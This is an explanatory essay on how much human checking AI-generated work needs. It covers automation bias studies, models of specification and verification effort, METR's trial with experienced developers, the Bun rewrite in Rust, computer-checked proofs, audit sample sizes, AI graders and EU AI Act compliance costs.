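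This supports the prediction about over-trust, at least for one AI model that was given explicit prices. It can't show whether missed errors stay constant as AI improves, because a full check of nine figures left no errors undetected.

### What human reviewers miss

People can miss an error even when they look directly at it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists,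 the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training in AI does not seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who could consult error-free AI advice with physicians who could consult advice containing errors. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the first group scored 84.9% and the second scored 14 percentage points lower, although physicians in the second group were free to ignore the advice.

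Other studies find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, and could revise their estimate after seeing AI advice. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments and from wrong to correct in 29, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong judgement more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

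These percentages aren't directly comparable with the mammogram results, which describe only the cases with wrong suggestions. In both of these studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from over-relying on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research showing that answering first reduces over-reliance.

According to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people who monitor for a rare signal detect it less reliably as it becomes rarer and as the session goes on. In the search model, k would therefore rise as AI improves. If the error rate fell from 10% to 3% but k doubled to 10 minutes, the threshold would also double, and about 17 errors would escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. The doubling of k is only an illustration, but a more accurate system could let more errors escape in this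 way, even with reviewers who choose their checking time well.

People respond to the effort of checking and repair roughly as the theory predicts. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who labelled data with the help of AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of participants at 2,784 and adds that people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. *Trusting the Tool* notes that the AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy compared with doing the task. Otherwise they can increase it, because the reviewer may also believe an explanation that merely sounds reasonable.

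Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and checked less after repeated success. Much of this is sensible, but some users stopped checking without noticing at the time. One asked an agent to implement something, looked at a few functions and carried on without reading the code.

Reviewers can also spend their time checking the wrong things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which people took fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Ten minutes of such checking might find far fewer than the 86% of errors that the search curve predicts when k is 5.

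### When a human reviewer lowers accuracy

In some experiments, people with AI do worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, which suggests that involving a physician lowered the score by about 14 points. However, the physicians used the model as a reference rather than reviewing a finished answer, so some may never have seen the answers that scored so well.

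In two later trials described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with AI outperformed physicians without it but did not clearly outperform AI alone. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that simply combining people and AI often does worse than the better of the two alone. They draw partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Most of these experiments predate the latest language models and many used simple classifiers, so the averages may not apply to current systems.

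Reviewers sometimes do harm by changing correct output, which Lijo's model leaves out. Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong outputs but spoils 5% of right ones. If the AI errs 20% of the time, the reviewer fixes 12 outputs in every 100 and spoils 4. If it errs 5% of the time, they fix 3 and spoil nearly 5, so the firm pays for the review and gets worse work. This reviewer improves accuracy only when the AI's error rate is above about 7.7%. Reviewers of a more accurate AI system therefore need to spoil fewer correct outputs, not just find more errors.

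The reviewer's skill relative to the AI also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased AI output greatly reduced the benefit.

A reviewer is most useful when they catch what the AI misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80% of hazards working alongside an AI that spots 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3), so together they catch 94%. If the person misses only hazards that the AI also misses, the pair catches 80%, the same as the person would alone. Automation bias brings the pair closer to the second case, because a person who has read the AI's answer is more likely to share its mistakes.

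Reviewers judge more independently when they decide before seeing the AI's answer, but this takes time. A radiologist might form an opinion of a scan quickly enough for this to be practical, but an analyst who has to write their own brief before reading the AI's saves no time.

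## Why some AI work is slow to check and some is not

In the search model, the five minutes a reviewer needed to find an error was only an illustration. An analyst can compare a revenue figure with a filing in under a minute, while a lawyer who doubts an argument may need a day to read the cases behind it. Verifiability is how easily and surely someone can establish that an output is correct. It depends mainly on how much the AI didn't know about the situation, whether anyone wrote down what good work looks like, whether a machine can test the result, and whether the checker has to work through the reasoning again.

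All four can affect a single brief. The revenue figures are quick to check because the checker can compare them with the filings. The wrong kind of operating margin is harder to catch, because only someone who knows the firm's convention would see a problem. Probably only the partner who will read the brief knows how long it should be. And if the brief argues that one of the companies is overvalued, the checker has to follow the argument and look for evidence it leaves out, which is much of the work of writing it.

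When errors become easier to find, it can make sense to spend longer checking. In the example from Lijo's model with a 1% error rate, halving the time it takes to find an error raises the best checking time from about 50 seconds to just over two minutes, because checking was barely worthwhile before and now clearly is.

### Specifying a task and checking the result

AI can make specifying a task easier without making the result easier to check, or the reverse. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, separates the two in a simple model. A task consists of E small decisions, such as which quarter to use or where to put a new function. A decision is novel if the AI can't predict what the person wants, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share of decisions that are novel. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces the AI can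 handle:

human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

The unit is the effort needed to specify one decision, and the other terms are averages per decision. "Novel" here means unfamiliar to the AI, so a choice that a developer has made a hundred times is still novel if the AI can't work out the reason for it.

Liang simulated tasks with different shares of novel decisions and with weaker and stronger AI. The simulations leave out the work of dividing up the task. Liang's settings imply this split of human effort per decision:

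| Simulated case | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| Weaker AI, 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Stronger AI, 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The stronger AI gets 70% of novel decisions right instead of 30%, and catches 80% of its own errors. This nearly eliminates the human work of correcting it but doesn't reduce the work of specifying the task, which becomes five-sixths of the remaining human effort.

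None of these numbers is a measurement. Liang chose them, including the setting that makes checking a decision at least twenty times cheaper than specifying one, so the model can't show which takes longer in practice. The main conclusion, that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, is also built in, and Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". It rests on five assumptions:

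- The decisions are roughly independent.
- Each decision is either novel or routine.
- Checking takes time in proportion to the amount of output.
- The person knows from the start what they want.
- The AI doesn't learn during the task.

Several of these often fail. One sentence from a manager can settle dozens of decisions, and many people find out what they want only when they see a draft. The assumption about checking fails when a machine can do it, and Liang adds a measure of verifiability, v, to allow for this. It runs from 0, where only a person can judge the output, to 1, where a machine can check all of it:

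effort per decision = ν × (1 − 0.8v) + 0.05 × (1 − v) + 0.02

Full machine checking cuts human effort from 0.17 to 0.04 on a routine task, where 10% of decisions are novel, and from 0.87 to 0.18 on a task where 80% are novel. A very unfamiliar task that a machine can check would therefore take about as much human effort as a routine task that a machine can't.

That may be too hopeful. The 0.8 in the formula means that an AI with good tests can work out most of the novel decisions by trial and error. But Liang also argues that tests don't reduce specification, because knowing that an output is wrong doesn't tell anyone what the right one is. The argument seems sounder than the formula when the tests don't exist yet, since writing a test is a way of specifying what the output should do. The formula is more plausible if somebody wrote the tests years ago for another purpose.

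### Context and standards the AI doesn't have

Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing directions on where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what format the deliverable should have. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests because they lacked this context, and it had particular difficulty working out what was missing.

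The experiment measured quality, not review time, and covered only one model, now more than a year old. Still, it shows that short requests lead to more failed drafts, which use up some of the time saved by writing less. In the GDPval formula, a fuller request that raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 50% saves about 40 minutes per task, so it is worth writing if the extra detail takes less time than that to add.

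The shortened requests left out only information that somebody had already written down. Much of what an experienced worker knows is never written down, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend heavily on such knowledge. Its acceptance rates are therefore probably higher than an office would see on its own work. Its review times may also be too low, because the graders had an unusually complete request to check each draft against.

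Writing down a standard once can improve every later task. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 general formatting instructions to convert its files into images and look for problems such as cut-off or overlapping text. It did this in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. Experts preferred its work to the human version 5 percentage points more often, which is worth about 20 minutes per task in the formula. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%, so a reviewer would have had to look at every slide.

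### METR's trial with experienced developers

Old software projects combine undocumented context with demanding standards. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's early 2025 trial of 16 developers who knew such projects well. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged about ten years in age and 1.1 million lines of code.

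Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own times, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the work.

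The 19% slowdown had a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times).

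Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, were idle somewhat more, and spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

Visible checking can't explain the whole slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes unaided and 119 with AI. Reviewing and waiting would then take about 16 minutes, so they couldn't account for all 19 extra minutes even if AI saved no time on the coding. Some checking was probably labeled as testing and debugging instead. This calculation is rough because the percentages come from only 44 of the tasks done with AI.

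Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated, and they spent time requesting and reading the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and started again by hand. The changes that developers accepted also took work. Three-quarters of developers said they read every line of AI code, all developers said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes.

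Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so kept using it when it slowed them down.
- They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked undocumented knowledge about the project.

One developer described a line of code that had to stay for an unusual backwards-compatibility case. The developers knew about the data that made it necessary, but the model lacked that information, and explaining it was hard. AI helped more where the developer was also new to the work. Someone using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when developers record changes) for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Across the trial, the slowdown was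 larger on the kinds of tasks developers had done before, although Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm comparisons between subgroups.

Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation. Developers who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. At first, METR knew of only one developer with more than 50 hours of experience, who appeared to be faster with AI. Another developer, who was slower with AI, later reported having over 100 hours. Across the two, the effect was roughly zero.

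Liang attributes the slowdown to high novelty, which meant that specifying and checking the work took more time than the AI saved. That fits the developers' accounts, but nobody measured the share of novel decisions in these tasks. One could use the model to explain a speedup just as easily by assuming the share was low.

Written standards add to the checking too, not just unwritten ones. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right on several of these projects without help, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A reviewer would have to check for these problems as well as whether the code worked.

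The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, and METR's later experiment pointed to a speedup. The trial is more useful for explaining why experts on old projects found AI output slow to use.

### How the choice of average changes the result

The 19% is based on a geometric mean, which gives the same weight to a proportional change on a short task as on a long one. If AI doubles the time for one task and halves it for another, the geometric mean shows no effect. But if the first task takes four hours unaided and the second takes ten minutes, the total time nearly doubles. Lijo's reanalysis gives both averages, with 95% intervals designed for a small number of developers:

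| Extra time with AI | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task (geometric mean) | 19% (−0.2% to 42%) | 23% (1% to 50%) |
| Total hours | 24% (0.4% to 53%) | 34% (9% to 64%) |

The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, so the adjusted figures are better. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Total hours show a larger slowdown because times varied more with AI, and very long tasks add more to a total than to a geometric mean.

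The 19% and 24% figures are both imprecise. Lijo's interval for the 19% just includes no effect, while METR's just excludes it. Lijo calculates that the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 25% or larger, and that detecting a 10% effect would have required about 1,350 tasks.

AI could have slowed developers on average without slowing most tasks. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Developers seem to have had some idea which tasks those were. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where developers had forecast the largest savings, so using AI only on those might have avoided the overall slowdown.

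### Software with an existing test suite

Checking can be much faster when the correct behaviour has already been recorded. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate the code into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project looking successful.

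Sumner had little need to specify what the new program should do, because it should do what the old one did. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run on either version. They contain about a million assertions, each of which compares something the program does with what it should do. Like the tests, Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, checks the code without anyone having to read it. It rejects many memory errors that had caused crashes in the Zig version.

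Sumner still had plenty to do. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Claude also listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner reviewed both documents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the AI agents began overwriting one another's work, so he had Claude change their instructions.

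For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, looking for problems. When he found one, he had Claude fix the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. At least two other instances of Claude also reviewed each change. In one case they caught code that compiled without complaint but would have released the same piece of memory twice. Human attention was still necessary, but it went into the process and not into reading more than a million new lines. (Eleven days is elapsed time, so it can't be used to work out how many hours Sumner saved.)

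Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had let many bugs through in the Zig version, and asks why they should be enough for a million lines that no person had reviewed. Andrew Kelley created Zig, and his foundation used to receive donations from Bun, so he isn't neutral either. But he is right about the limits of testing. Passing the tests shows only that the new version behaves like the old one in the cases they cover, so bugs can survive elsewhere. Rust's compiler catches some of these bugs, but it catches fewer in code marked "unsafe", where it doesn't enforce all its rules. Sumner planned to reduce the amount of such code only after the release.

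The evidence from use is mixed. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet out, which supports the claim that Anthropic was already using it.

The public release took much longer. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found no stable release by 27 July. He counted 2,475 open pull requests (proposed changes to the software, which someone normally reviews before merging) from Bun's automated account, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists repeated postponements up to 17 August, by which time the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. The French site Developpez reports in *Bun, le moteur d'exécution Javascript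 racheté par Anthropic* that version 1.4, with the Rust code, has since come out.

So at least three months passed between the end of the 11-day translation and a stable release. Some of the delay had other causes, since Bun's team said the release would also fix more than 3,000 issues. The open pull requests suggest that AI was proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them, but they don't measure faults in the translation. Even if checking and repair took all three months, the rewrite was still faster than the year Sumner estimated it would take by hand.

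### Computer-checked proofs

Machine checking is most thorough in mathematics. Tests try a program on particular cases, whereas a proof checker such as Lean examines every step of a proof written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, regardless of how plausible the proof looks or whether a person or an AI wrote it. Liang lists proofs among the outputs that need not take people more effort to check as they get longer.

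Checking a long proof by hand can take years, because referees have to reconstruct the reasoning. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After about four years, a panel of referees said they were 99% certain it was right but could not fully verify it. Hales and his colleagues finished a computer-checked version in 2014, after spending more than a decade translating the argument into formal steps. An AI system that writes formal proofs does much of that translation, and a program can then check the result quickly.

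People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, so the remaining human work is mostly specification, in Liang's terms. If an author accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. The statement and its definitions take expertise to read, but they are usually far shorter than the proof.

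A proof can also pass a checker without anybody understanding it. A mathematician who only needs the result can use it straight away. One who wants to know why it is true, or to adapt the method to another problem, still has to work through the argument, and the checker does little to shorten that. AI may save the first mathematician months and the second much less.

Programmers face a similar problem when they maintain code that passes its tests but nobody on the team has read. Sumner dealt with it by keeping the Rust version as close as possible to the Zig original, so that engineers who knew the old code could navigate the new code. A mathematician reading an unfamiliar proof usually has no such original.

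## Testing a system on a new task before relying on it

If no proof checker or existing set of tests can judge an AI system's work, a firm needs people to check a sample to find out how often the system errs. A benchmark score is a poor substitute, because accuracy on one kind of work is weak evidence of accuracy on another. One of the four models Ahuja tested on financial documents got 92.7% of all items right, but only 31.9% on reconciliation, where it had to work out whether a closing balance followed from the opening balance and a list of transactions. At most about a tenth of the items can have been reconciliation, so the low score there had little effect on the overall score.

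A single success on the right task isn't much better evidence. Ahuja assessed 72 combinations of model, task and instructions. In 57 of them, the model got a case entirely right at least once, but only 32 of those 57 met Ahuja's standard for production use. When the models compared several documents, repeated runs on identical input agreed exactly on only 53% of items.

### What a local test needs

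The test cases should be a random sample of the work the firm expects to give the system, including badly scanned pages and unusual clients. They should also be new to the model, which may otherwise have seen the answers in training. Lijo dealt with this by using company filings made after the models' training data was collected.

The firm has to agree on what counts as a fault and how many faults it will accept before anyone looks at the results. Ahuja's production standard has four parts: at least 99% of items are right, repeated runs give the same answer, at least 95% of quoted passages appear in the source, and the model's stated confidence tends to be higher when it is right. Three combinations failed only because their answers changed between runs. The thresholds are one practitioner's judgement, and Ahuja published them so that others could dispute them.

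Someone qualified then has to decide which outputs are right. Experts often disagree about open-ended work, as GDPval's graders did, so the firm also needs a rule for settling disagreements.

The answer key needs checking too. In one case in Ahuja's study, a client's figures fell below every size threshold in the EU's financial markets rules, but the key listed the client as meeting them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same mistake. The study's automatic checks all passed, and Ahuja found the error only by looking into a result that seemed implausible.

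Ahuja had tried to rule out such errors in four of the six tasks, including this one, by choosing the values first and generating documents around them. That makes the figures in the answer key exact, but someone still has to apply the legal rule to them correctly. Generated documents are also cleaner than real ones, so the system will probably do worse on real work than in the test.

### How many clean outputs it takes

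Suppose the system's true error rate is q and each output is an independent draw. The chance that n audited outputs are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 60 clean outputs, the error rate is probably below 5%, and after 300 it is probably below 1%. In the earlier example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%, and Lijo calculates that a firm needs 352 clean outputs before it can stop checking.

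A single failure changes this a lot:

| Failures found | Upper bound if found in 352 outputs | Outputs needed to show a rate below 0.85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 352 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 558 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 741 |

A firm that finds one failure in 352 outputs can't simply audit another 206 and apply the second row. If it plans to stop at 352 when there are no failures and continue to 558 when there is one, a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. The firm should fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

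Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, comfortably below the limit, has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean outputs in a row. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 70%. To give an acceptable system a reasonable chance of passing, a firm needs to use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

Auditors can also miss faults. In the search model, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, a 15-minute audit catches 95% of errors. Because it misses the other 5%, the number of clean audits needed rises from 352 to about 370. A larger sample won't help auditors find faults that depend on a convention they don't know.

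If a higher error rate is acceptable, the test can be much smaller. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and it takes about 67 error-free briefs to show that the rate is lower. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 2.1%, so at those stakes a firm could have skipped the review. However, the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. Errors on the same filings may well occur together, so these 140 briefs are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated ones.

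### Why picking the reliable tasks exaggerates reliability

Many firms will want to know which of their tasks a system can do unchecked, not just how well it does overall. A firm might collect ten drafts for each task and call a task reliable if at least nine of them pass. In an example of Lijo's, the system's true success rate is 80% on every task, but 37.6% of tasks meet that standard by luck, with an average success rate of 93% in the test. The firm would therefore expect errors in 7% of later drafts on those tasks, when the actual rate would be 20%.

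The same thing happens when a firm tries several models or prompts, picks the best one, and reports its score on the same cases. The firm can avoid this by choosing with half of the drafts and measuring with the other half, which gave the correct 80% in Lijo's simulation. It can also name the tasks before collecting any data, as in the consultants experiment.

Splitting the drafts only partly determines how many tasks are reliable. Lijo considers a case where success rates vary between tasks and 22.5% of tasks are at least 90% reliable. With ten drafts per task, even data on an unlimited number of tasks would only place the share between 8% and 41%. More drafts per task would narrow the range, but each one takes an expert's time.

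### When testing pays for itself

If each audit takes 15 minutes, 352 audits take 5,280 minutes, or 88 hours. If passing the test lets the firm drop a 10-minute check on each brief, the firm recovers those 88 hours after 528 briefs. A team that writes 300 briefs a year reaches that number in about 21 months, but a team that writes 20 a year needs more than 26 years, so it should keep checking.

Firms can reduce the staff time a test takes by auditing work they would have checked anyway. Each audit then adds only five minutes to the usual ten-minute check, and the team recovers that time after 176 further outputs. But the test needs 352 briefs, which take 14 months to arrive even at 300 a year.

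Ten minutes also overstates the saving from dropping the old check, because that check caught some errors. If the true error rate is just below 0.85%, a ten-minute check prevents about 4.3 minutes of later trouble per output on average. Dropping it then saves only 5.7 minutes per output, and it takes about 930 outputs to recover the time spent on the test. For a system that almost never errs, it takes close to 528.

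The error rate the firm can accept matters more than any of this. With the 4.5% limit from Lijo's experiment, the firm recovers the time spent on 67 audits of 15 minutes each after about 100 outputs. Testing is therefore easiest to justify for frequent work with modest consequences. Rare work with serious consequences needs the largest sample and has the fewest outputs over which to recover the testing time.

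### Using AI graders to reduce expert labelling

Firms could also have another AI system do most of the grading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* explains the difficulty: a few human labels give an imprecise estimate, while a large number of AI grades give a biased one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and several related papers therefore combine the two. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of outputs that both the experts and the AI have graded to correct the AI's grades on a large set:

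estimated error rate = AI's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − AI's rate on the shared set)

Suppose the AI finds faults in 8% of 2,000 outputs. On another 200 outputs that experts also grade, the AI finds faults in 9% and the experts in 6%. The AI seems to overstate the error rate by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 is 5%. The correction works whatever causes the bias, but its precision depends on how closely the AI's grades follow the experts'.

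Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert labels a study still needs. Let n* be the number it would need without AI, N the number of outputs the AI grades, and R² the share of the variation in the experts' ratings that the AI's ratings explain. Kim's formula can be rearranged as

expert labels needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

A study that would need 200 expert labels without AI needs only 65 if the AI grades 2,000 outputs and the R² between its grades and the experts' labels is 0.70. Grading millions more outputs would only reduce that to 60. With an R² of 0.1, AI grades are almost useless, since 400 of them reduce the number of expert labels needed from 100 to 92. The firm has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the firm will collect too few labels.

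Measured savings have been smaller than in Kim's main example. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that earlier studies rarely found AI grades to be worth more than 50% extra expert labels, which means saving about a third of the labelling. It also proves that no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the labels when the grader is no more accurate than the system it is grading. In the paper's experiments, larger savings were possible only when strong models graded much weaker ones. The models tested are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a firm uses.

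An R² of 0.70 would exceed that limit, so Kim's example requires a grader that is better at judging the work than the system is at doing it. This is plausible where checking is much easier than producing, as with figures the grader can look up, but less likely for a legal argument.

A grader can agree with experts almost all the time and still miss every fault. If 99% of outputs are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 99% of the time.

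In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test that uses an AI grader to check whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Experts label a small set of outputs to measure how often the grader misses faults and how often it flags good work. The test then adjusts the limit to account for both kinds of mistake and for uncertainty about how common they are. The paper's main illustration uses 100 expert labels, 10,000 AI grades and a limit of 25%.

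A limit of 0.85% is much harder to test this way. Suppose the grader catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. It will flag 5.0% of a flawless system's outputs and 5.7% of the outputs of a system exactly at the limit. Telling these apart requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, even a flawless system would need roughly 2,400 expert labels to have a 50% chance of passing, whereas 352 would be enough without the AI grader. The firm also needs examples of real faults to estimate what share the grader catches, and at an error rate of 0.85%, 352 outputs contain about three. AI graders are therefore more useful for estimating a moderate error rate than for showing that a very low one is low enough to stop checking.

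*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to decide when a grader is certain enough to give a verdict, so that the share of wrong verdicts stays below a chosen level. An uncertain grader first searches the web, then passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. The guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the ones people labelled.

### What forces a new test

A clean test is evidence about one version of a system doing one task on one kind of input. OpenAI alone released at least four new versions of its main model between December 2025 and September 2026. If it takes 528 outputs to save as much time as one full test uses, a firm that adopted each version and ran the test every three months would need to produce about 40 outputs a week to recover that time. It could keep an older version for as long as the supplier offers it, or run a smaller test on the new one if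 it has good reason to expect at least the same accuracy. But a smaller test gives a weaker bound, and the new version may fail in different places.

Retesting is cheap when the correct answers can be reused. The revenue figure in a filing stays the same whichever model writes the brief, and a program can check the brief against it. Lijo's experiment took 540 AI sessions and would have cost $9.27 at list prices, not counting the time spent designing it. For open-ended work, though, experts have to grade every new set of outputs. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared AI models with experts on executive decisions, warns that adding newer models to the comparison becomes less feasible as the organisation loses access to its experts. A new panel would also give somewhat different scores, so part of any apparent change could come from the graders.

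AI graders need retesting as well. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) rated graders from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Reusing one model's calibration for both could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A firm risks this mistake if it calibrates its grader on the old version of a system and then uses that grader to approve the new version.

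Inputs and rules can change while the model stays the same. An analyst's firm might start covering foreign companies that follow different accounting conventions, or move from electronic filings to scanned ones. If a regulator raises a size threshold, some of the test's reference answers become wrong, and a system that still matches them will seem reliable when it isn't. The firm has to correct those answers before running the test.

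### Official cost estimates in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to test accuracy and robustness and to design the systems so that people can oversee them. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the European Commission's 2021 proposal, estimated that five requirements, including these, would cost €29,277 a year for a typical AI product worth €170,000. Accuracy and robustness account for €10,733 of that. The figures are estimates that the researchers discussed with developers and users of AI, not costs that firms had recorded.

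The accuracy work alone takes 1,205 minutes of labour, or about 20 hours. If staff spent all of it on 15-minute audits, they could check 80 outputs. Finding no errors in those 80 would show an error rate below about 3.7%, which may be enough for some products but is well above the 0.85% in the earlier example. Each customer's local testing would presumably add to this time.

The study allows 1,620 minutes of labour a year for human oversight, worth €864 at its rate of €32 an hour. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics*, a weaker source, gives €7,764 for oversight within the same total, and the difference would have to come from extra staff or bought-in services. The study describes the requirement mainly as building in safeguards, such as measures against automation bias and ways to interrupt the system. The 1,620 minutes can't cover people reviewing every output of a busy system,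 since that allows only 135 checks of 12 minutes each.

The total cost is 17% of the product's value, and critics of the law applied that percentage to all AI spending. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that worked on the study, replied that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems. It added that 17% is an upper bound because it includes work that firms would do anyway. After allowing for that work, the study estimated the cost at €18,629, or 11% of the product's value.

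Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, amendments adopted this year postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the law, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The delay came partly because the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines. They published a standard on quality management in October but are still developing the others for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly delayed the rules and left the law's demands on high-risk systems too heavy.

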